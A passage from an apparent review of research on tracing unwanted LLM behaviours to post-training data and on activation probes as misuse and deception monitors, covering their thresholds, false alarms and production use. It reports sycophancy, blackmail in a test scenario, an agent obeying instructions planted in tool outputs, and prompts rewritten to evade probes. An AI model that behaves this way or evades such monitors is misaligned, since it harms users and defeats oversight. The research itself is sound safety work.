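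They also found that the riskier examples tended to have longer replies. Training on long, open-ended answers may make a model less likely to refuse. But refusals are usually short, so the compliance direction could also contain a component for length, and the filter would then tend to pick out long replies whether or not they did any harm. Building the direction from refusals and harmful replies of equal length would help separate these explanations.

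Datasets without planted bad data have no labels for the examples that caused a problem, so only retraining the model can show whether a filter removed the right ones. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* uses this test for a harmful behaviour that arose in OLMo 2 without any bad data being planted.

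## Retraining experiments on developers' own post-training data

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant in several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns to make an accepted reply more likely relative to a rejected reply to the same prompt. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, publishes its post-training data and the model from each stage, so outside researchers can change the data, repeat a stage and measure the effect.

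Two retraining studies got different results. In OLMo 2, removing training examples selected by a probe cut a harmful behaviour by 63%. In OLMo 3, similar removals mostly worked no better than removing random examples. The most likely explanation is that a limited set of examples caused the behaviour in OLMo 2, while no such set caused most of the behaviours in OLMo 3.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

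In a Goodfire study, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri examined harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. In one example, a user asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused every time. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of replies when the request included the word limit.

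To trace this change, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 prompts on which only the DPO model gave harmful replies, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They then ran both models' replies to each prompt through the SFT model and averaged its activations over each reply. The behaviour vector is the average difference between the two:

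v = average over prompts of [h(p, DPO reply) − h(p, SFT reply)]

Each training example has a datapoint vector, which is the same kind of difference between its accepted and rejected replies:

d = h(p, accepted reply) − h(p, rejected reply)

An example's score is the cosine similarity between v and d. It is high if the accepted reply differs from the rejected one in the way that the DPO model's replies differ from the SFT model's. As with projection difference, whatever the two replies have in common largely cancels out.

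Before ranking any data, they tested v by steering the SFT model with it. At layer 20, adding v made the model comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its replies to the same requests without one. The requests without the instruction are a useful control, because a vector that generally weakened refusal should have affected both sets. However, they chose the layer using the same 120 prompts they later used to score the retrained models, which may have slightly favoured the probe.

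In the top-ranked examples, the accepted reply complied with a crude or sexually explicit request and the rejected reply refused. The lowest-ranked examples showed the reverse. In one, the accepted reply refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The vector's ranking therefore seems to reflect compliance in general, not only compliance with formatting instructions.

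The researchers repeated DPO after changing the data in three ways.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping the labels can have a larger effect than removal because it trains the model to refuse where the original data trained it to comply. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics, while removal had no noticeable effect on mathematics or on following instructions. Both changes slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

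The 84% comes from a much larger change. Twenty models wrote the replies, and if each wrote an equal share, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the other two rows. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compared each example with the 150 prompt vectors separately and took the highest similarity.

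Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language-model judge that rated each reply's toxicity. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the probe's 150 prompts, two models each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it, for a total of 3.2 million replies. The gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

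The probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. When they removed the fewest pairs, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe. A developer who wants to delete as little data as possible might therefore prefer one of those two methods, even though both cost more.

### Broad behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that become more common in OLMo 3 during SFT:

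- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked about 25,000 training examples using several methods. One was a probe, a logistic regression fitted to replies that a larger OLMo model had written to show or avoid the behaviour. They also used a language-model judge, activation methods based on Goodfire's, and EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

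Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. Removing the 10% of examples that the probe ranked highest did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The run that used the probe for ethical frameworks probably failed to produce a working assistant, so its apparent success is doubtful. The retrained model scored like the model before SFT on every other behaviour too.

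Two further experiments didn't depend on ranking the examples correctly. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold mark from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. They also trained a model only on coding problems. It developed most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, although it used bold and validated feelings less often than the model trained on the full mixture.

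Training on code alone did not increase refusal. Refusal returned when Rosser and Lee added the quarter of examples that the probe or judge had ranked highest for it. This is good evidence that refusal depends on particular examples and that both methods could find them.

Both studies changed how often a model refused requests by removing examples from its training data. Goodfire removed examples that rewarded compliance, and the model complied less often with requests it should have refused. Rosser and Lee removed examples of refusal, and their model refused less often.

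### Finding bad examples and reducing misalignment

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on planted data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model on the rest, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

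| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

How well a method works depends on more than the number of bad examples it finds. The activation method left 191 more bad examples in the training data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model gave only about half as many misaligned answers. A developer who compared the two methods only by how many bad examples they found would have ranked EK-FAC higher. The probe found only 5.6 percentage points more of the bad examples than EK-FAC, but misalignment fell to 2.65% with the probe and 12.15% with EK-FAC.

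One possible reason is that some bad examples do more damage than others, as Paulo and colleagues found for bad career advice. But influence functions are designed to find the most damaging examples, so it is surprising that EK-FAC did worst. It may also matter which harmless examples a method removes, since harmless conversations can counteract the bad advice.

Each rate is based on 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be chance, but the 6-point gap between EK-FAC and the activation method is too large for that. Retraining with a different data order can also change the result, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain without repeated runs.

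The misalignment probe's success on the planted data makes it less likely that Rosser and Lee's methods didn't work. It does not prove that the probes for the other behaviours were good, because each behaviour had its own direction. The probe for presenting both sides could have measured something else even if the misalignment probe was accurate.

### When a better probe would not help

The experiment with code is stronger evidence because it needs no probe. If coding problems alone make a model present both sides of political issues, then using even a perfect probe to remove every example of presenting both sides will not prevent the behaviour, because the coding problems will remain.

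Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that OLMo 3 had already learned many of these behaviours before SFT, since its earlier training included instructions, conversations and worked reasoning. On this view, SFT mainly makes the model act consistently as an assistant, and the behaviours come with that role, so almost any assistant data would have the same effect.

They tested this by making the pre-SFT model start its reasoning with "Okay", as it often did unprompted when it reasoned. They also looked separately at its usable answers, since its answers often strayed from the question. Both changes moved its scores towards those of the post-SFT model, and for some behaviours they closed the gap. A clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

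The conclusion is stronger for some behaviours than for others. Validating feelings was weaker after training on code alone, and in another test the pre-SFT model often failed to do it even when given the start of a reply that was about to do so. SFT apparently teaches this behaviour to some extent, so a better method might find a set of examples that teach it. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of OLMo 3, without the intermediate training on assistant-like data, removing 10% of the examples had more effect on validating feelings. Even then, models that scored lower for the behaviours often gave fewer usable answers overall.

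The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. Rosser and Lee used a 1% sample of Ai2's SFT data and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. Only 0.2% of the examples explicitly validate feelings, or about 50 in a sample of 25,000. A full training run would contain thousands and might teach the behaviour in a way that the small run did not.

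### The same method applied to sycophancy

The two OLMo studies differ in training stage, scale and the behaviour they target. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. The researchers applied Goodfire's method to preference training, as in the OLMo 2 study, but they targeted sycophancy in OLMo 3 and used Ai2's own training settings rather than a small-scale imitation.

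The researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 questions and 11 kinds of objection. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. They built a behaviour vector from this change at layer 20, where it had the strongest causal effect. They then removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, but sycophancy did not fall. A behaviour learned in full-scale preference training therefore cannot always be filtered out, even with the method that had worked on OLMo 2.

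The data contained no obvious examples to remove. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn of conversation, and a text search found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact. In those, the user was usually asking for something the model had missed, and both replies complied. Across the dataset, accepted replies were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user.

The cause seems to be a difference between the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the dataset, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every accepted reply and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected reply. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO trains a model to become more like the source of the accepted replies and less like the source of the rejected ones, so it can make the model more sycophantic even when no single pair shows the difference.

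Blank and colleagues tested this by generating new replies with different pairs of models and training 15 new versions of OLMo 3. If s_C and s_R are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the accepted and rejected replies, the quantity

ln(s_C / s_R)

explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. For the original pair it is ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1, and training on that half of the data gave a rate of 35%. Swapping all its labels changes the sign to −3.1, and the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the 12% before DPO.

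They also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reach the sycophancy of the full dataset, so a developer could remove over 70% of the data at random without reducing sycophancy. The cause could still be concentrated in a subset of the pairs. If 20,000 pairs caused all the sycophancy and any 5,000 of them were enough, random removal would give the same result, but a perfect filter would eliminate the sycophancy. The results of changing the source models and the lack of explicit examples make this less likely. A practical remedy is to choose source models with similar rates of sycophancy, which requires no probe.

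### Replacing replies instead of removing them

Even when researchers find the right examples, removing them may not be the best use of that knowledge. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained a Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When the replies came from a stronger Gemini model, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers instead used OLMo's original replies to the same prompts.

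The researchers then mixed the two sets of replies. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either reply mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 prompts where either reply involved role-play.

| Replies on the selected prompts | Replies on all other prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
| OLMo | Gemini | Mostly absent |
| None, prompts removed | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

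Changing the replies to the selected prompts could add or remove the behaviour, so these prompts clearly matter. Yet removing the prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because the remaining Gemini replies contain milder signs of the same behaviour, and the model generalises from those when nothing contradicts them. OLMo's replies give the model examples of what to do instead, which may also help explain why swapping labels worked better than removal in OLMo 2.

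None of the other selections affected date confusion more than a random mixture of the same size would have, but almost all of them affected blackmail. Using Gemini's replies to 89 prompts from a safety dataset was enough to increase blackmail. Role-play is therefore only one of several kinds of data that can transfer it.

Google DeepMind's explanation for the failure of filtering also applies to attribution scores. If any large enough part of the dataset produces a behaviour, removing a few examples has almost no effect, so ranking the examples correctly does not help.

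### Small causes in Tülu 3

Other unwanted behaviours do have small, identifiable causes. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn accidental patterns because developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets. Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, sometimes answers formally worded questions with code when they have nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

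Their tracing tool, TURF, uses written descriptions instead of a model's activations. A language model lists ten properties of every training prompt and ten of every reply. Given a bad reply, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar reply descriptions in the training data and counts how many of their prompts share each property. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary. This count shows only a correlation, so the researchers also retrained models to test for causation.

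One experiment examined Tülu 3's habit of rejecting true statements about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he had not invented it. Its training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, with replies that corrected them. The model had apparently learned to deny the premise of any question in this format.

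Removing these examples made the model reject fewer true facts. Adding questions in the same format with true premises also worked, and every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Adding examples has an advantage if the developer wants the model to keep correcting false premises, because it shows the model when a correction is appropriate. The same remedy works for a contaminated probe.

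Removing the larger dataset that contained the 250 examples lowered the general rate of denials further. So even this narrow behaviour depended partly on data outside those examples, though filtering was still somewhat useful.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find such problems before training. They run an SAE on the accepted and rejected replies in Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, and measure which latents are more active on the accepted ones. To reduce the effect of feature splitting, they group latents that tend to activate together. A group that is more active on accepted replies should become more active in the model's own replies after DPO.

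In a Llama-3.1-8B model, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed during training. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because those prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Since the same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements, the two could match perfectly even for a wrongly labelled group. Independent evidence supports one prediction, which was based on the SAE's indication that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests confirmed that the model refused fewer of these requests after DPO.

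One way to correct such a problem is reward shaping. In theory, preference training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward implied by the preferences and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Reward shaping subtracts a concept score s from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Suppose β is 1 and the preferences give replies with bold text an extra reward of 0.7. Training would make those replies about twice as likely relative to other replies, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. If s is 1 for replies with bold text and 0 otherwise, setting λ to 0.7 cancels the extra reward. But if s also responds to tables and emojis, the correction will discourage them too.

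Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of error when they targeted one formatting habit at a time. They counted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and dashes by searching the output rather than relying on a judge. Filtering with a linear probe for one habit reduced all five, as if the probe measured style in general. SAE latents had fewer side effects but reduced formatting less overall, probably because each latent covered only some uses of a habit. The quality of the direction clearly limited the intervention in both cases.

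Some of Bhalla and colleagues' methods returned formatting to its level before DPO, while deleting bold marks from OLMo 3's SFT data had no effect. These results are compatible because Bhalla and colleagues targeted only the formatting that preference training had added, not the formatting the model already used after SFT.

In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Steering towards refusal on the accepted replies during training was less successful, and the refusal vector had less effect on the model afterwards. Steering on the rejected replies worked better. As in Riché and colleagues' comparison, both the quality of a direction and how training used it seem to matter.

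The corrections were much less reliable for behaviours tied to particular prompts. Bhalla and colleagues targeted flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links in replies on sensitive subjects. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction still increased during DPO after they removed matching examples with a text search. The earlier SFT data contained many more similar examples, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before DPO.

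## Probes as filters and triggers while a model runs

A developer who cannot remove a behaviour by changing the training data can still try to catch it while the model runs. When a monitor's score for a message or reply passes a threshold, the system can block the reply, pass the exchange to a stronger classifier, or make the model try again. How well this works depends not only on the quality of the probe's direction but also on how the monitor combines token scores, where the threshold lies, how rare harmful cases are, and what happens after a flag.

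### From many token scores to one

A linear probe gives every token a score, and pooling combines these scores into a single number. Suppose a probe scores harmless tokens −1 and harmful ones 3, and the monitor flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. The table compares four ways of pooling. In the moving average, each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and the monitor keeps the highest value.

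| Text | Mean | Highest token | Highest moving average | Highest ten-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful tokens in a row among 20 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10 harmful tokens in a row among 1,000 | −0.96 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by accident | −0.99 | 5 | 2 | −0.4 |

The mean misses the harmful request in the long text because the harmless tokens dilute its score. The highest token score and the moving average catch it, but they also raise a false alarm on the third text. Only the ten-token mean classifies all three texts correctly.

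Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same trade-off at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe they selected for further tests is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It takes the weighted mean within each ten-token window and keeps the highest mean.

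| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

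The two linear probes differ only in their pooling and in the threshold chosen to suit it, so pooling can determine whether a probe works at all on long inputs. The linear probes may also have been weaker than necessary. On other datasets, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression, and Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. Training on long prompts fixed the poor performance on long inputs without new pooling, but it took 22 times the resources.

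### Thresholds and rare events

A probe's threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. With the weight for missed attacks lowered to 1, the same kind of probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

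Ordinary traffic gets such a high weight because almost all messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful messages and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its flags are right. Yet the probe is excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, which is 0.995 at these rates if the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow normal curves of equal width. Unlike the share of correct flags, AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful messages are. For half of the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%.

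Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared monitors' AUROCs with their performance as alarms. On a set of high-stakes messages, a monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Some of this shortfall arose because the threshold was stricter than the 5% limit required. Gao had only 69 harmless examples for setting it and had to use the highest of their scores, and the false-alarm rate on the test data was 0.7%.

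A stricter limit on the false-alarm rate requires many more harmless examples. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^m. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 59 examples when α is 5%, and about 3,000 when α is 0.1%.

Gao's most extreme result comes from a Qwen agent that read tool outputs containing planted instructions. A probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out, with an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. But when Gao grouped the attempts into cases of ten, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was far too strict. Another probe on the same test raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases at a threshold set for 10%. A threshold that is right for one set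 of tasks can therefore be wrong for the next, even if the probe ranks examples well on both.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can make the alarm worse. Gao trained a refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting failed.

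False alarms can accumulate when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. If the checks are not independent, the chance can be anywhere between 5% and 50%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) concludes that a deployed alarm needs a threshold set for whole episodes rather than single calls.

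### Adding a second stage

Developers can make a probe's high false-alarm rate tolerable by sending flagged messages to a stronger classifier instead of blocking them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this combination of activation probes and language-model monitors. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two stages make independent errors, their catch rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates.

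The table continues the example of a million messages, adding a second stage that also catches 90% of harmful messages with a 1% false alarm rate. The last row assumes normal curves, as before, and a looser threshold at which the probe catches about 98% of harmful messages with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Design | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
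|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second stage repeats half of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 5,049 | 1.6% |
| Looser probe, then second stage, independent errors | 88 | 500 | 15% |

Lowering the probe's threshold recovers most of the harmful messages lost by adding a second stage, but the second stage must then read about 50,000 messages instead of 10,000. The third row shows how much the second stage's benefit depends on the two classifiers making independent errors. If the same harmless texts confuse both, the second stage adds computation and removes few false alarms. This is likely if both were trained on data with the same artefact.

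### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Their two-stage system uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On the weighted error measure, the selected probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. Combining them gave a lower error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The paper gives both 3% and 8% as the share of prompts sent to Flash. The saving is too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap. Neither probes nor language models were robust to prompts rewritten to escape detection. The selected probe missed 42% of these, and Flash missed 21%.

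Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system decides on a weighted sum of the two scores:

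final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would train the probe to give that opening a high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by the exponential of the averaged score. If the opening scores −2 and a later passage scores 2, the later passage gets e²/(e² + e⁻²) ≈ 98% of the weight, so the probe can keep giving the opening a low score. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts almost all of the penalty on the highest-scoring passage, which discourages false alarms.

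In use, Anthropic's probe smooths its scores with a moving average, a kind of pooling that did badly in Google DeepMind's tests. The results probably differ partly because Anthropic trained its probe using smoothed scores, while Google DeepMind trained its linear probe on plain means and added the moving average afterwards. Google DeepMind also tested different subjects and much longer inputs.

| Anthropic's systems | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test attacks |
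|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe's clearest benefit is the eightfold fall in compute between the last two rows. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* highlights an 87% drop in refusals, but the baseline is the original system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The two-stage design without a probe refused slightly less than the one with it. The evidence for better security is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous design's rate they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance.

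A second stage needs independence from the first, and Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 attempted attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the researchers chose the best weights on the same test data.

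During a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges (55,000 per million), and the full system flagged 0.05% (500 per million). If 100 per million were truly harmful, as in the example above, at most a fifth of the final flags could be right. Anthropic has not published the true proportion.

Even an accurate probe can't help where the filter isn't running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

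### Training a probe on very few positive examples

Google DeepMind trained its probes on about 1,900 short attacks, but a developer who wants to detect deception might have only a few confirmed cases, along with many examples of ordinary behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The other was to recognise dishonest replies by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they otherwise give.

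Training sets with many more negative than positive examples (1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty) raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with sets that had equal numbers of each. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made little difference to AUROC.

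Adding spam emails written by a language model also helped. Doubling the positives this way improved the probes about as much as doubling them with real emails, but performance fell when synthetic examples outnumbered real ones by ten to one or more, perhaps because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

"Reliable" in the title refers to performance on new examples from the same two datasets. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages, the extra negatives lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points. They note that spam is an easy concept for a modern model and that detecting it doesn't guarantee success at detecting complex misalignment. The same 1% false-alarm rate made over 99% of flags wrong in the example above.

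A small set of positives also raises the risk of artefacts. For instance, if all three known cases of deception are about finance, the extra negatives need to include many honest conversations about finance.

### Asking the model to try again

A flag can also trigger a correction. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* on arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replacing an earlier result with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. In all five model variants, a linear probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of error missing from its training data. But among the problems with a planted error, its AUROC for predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

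The experiment tested three responses to a flag. *Reprompting* adds an instruction to recheck the work. *Replacing the prior step* makes the model redo the step before the flag. *Branch-and-pick* generates several versions of the next step and keeps the one with the lowest error score from the probe. The table gives the totals for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems, all with planted errors.

| Response | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
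|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing the prior step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

Replacing the prior step corrected 21 answers and spoiled 16, a net gain of five. Branch-and-pick corrected four and spoiled one, a net gain of three. Goel and colleagues prefer branch-and-pick because it does less damage, and in Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and spoiled none. These numbers are too small to establish that either method helps. If a method were equally likely to correct or to spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 16 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time. According to the paper's abstract, reprompting also spoiled correct answers, but in the Qwen results reprompting changed nothing.

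Branch-and-pick takes roughly ten times as much compute to generate an answer. It also uses the probe's score as its measure of success, so it may select incorrect steps that the probe scores highly over correct ones. Similarly, optimising against a probe during training can make the probe less informative.

A more accurate probe would hardly have improved these results. The probe already fired on 96 to 100% of the problems with planted errors. Redoing the earlier step cut this to between 32 and 39%, so it apparently removed much of what the probe was detecting, but the models answered few more problems correctly. They had little to gain from a repair because, without extended reasoning, they solved only 23 to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, and the planted errors lowered this by at most 8 points.

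## Audits: how to test a direction before relying on it

An audit compares a direction with null directions, which lack the concept but should otherwise resemble the direction as closely as possible. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) audited a difference-in-means direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They fixed their thresholds before seeing the results.

### Matching the dose

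A fair comparison needs vectors that affect the model equally strongly, but vectors of the same length can have very different effects. For example, if a model's predictions were ten times as sensitive to the first activation entry as to the second, a vector along the first would change the output much more than an equally long vector along the second, even if neither had anything to do with sycophancy.

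Luo and colleagues therefore matched vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They ran the model on neutral prompts and measured how much steering changed its next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. They adjusted each vector's strength c until the average divergence, κ, was between 0.09 and 0.11. For scale, shifting two tokens' probabilities from 50% each to 71% and 29% gives a divergence of about 0.10.

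For small interventions,

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

effect on the behaviour ≈ c v · ∇s ≈ √(2κ) (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the activations, and ∇s is the gradient of the behaviour score. In the example, F has diagonal entries 100 and 1, so a vector along the first coordinate gets a tenth of the strength of one along the second. Once κ is fixed, a vector has a larger effect only if it changes the behaviour more for the same amount of general disruption.

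Comparisons between models have the same problem. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With one fixed layer and strength, the effect grew steadily with model size, but the same nominal strength amounted to between 12 and 27% of the length of a typical activation, depending on the model. When they set the strength as a fraction of that length, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, although the confidence interval still allows moderate growth. They note that equal fractions may still disturb different models unequally, which is a reason to prefer matching by KL divergence.

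### Three kinds of null direction

Luo and colleagues compared the sycophancy direction with three kinds of null direction, using 320 of each kind. They measured the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer minus its preference for the sycophantic one, averaged over 128 items. Steering with the sycophancy direction raised this difference by 4.23.

| Null direction | How they built it | 95th percentile of effect | Nulls that beat the real direction | Adjusted p |
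|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction equally likely | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 |
| Random within the main axes | A random mix of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 |
| Sign-randomised | The original pairs, with a coin toss deciding whether to reverse each pair's difference | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .01558 |

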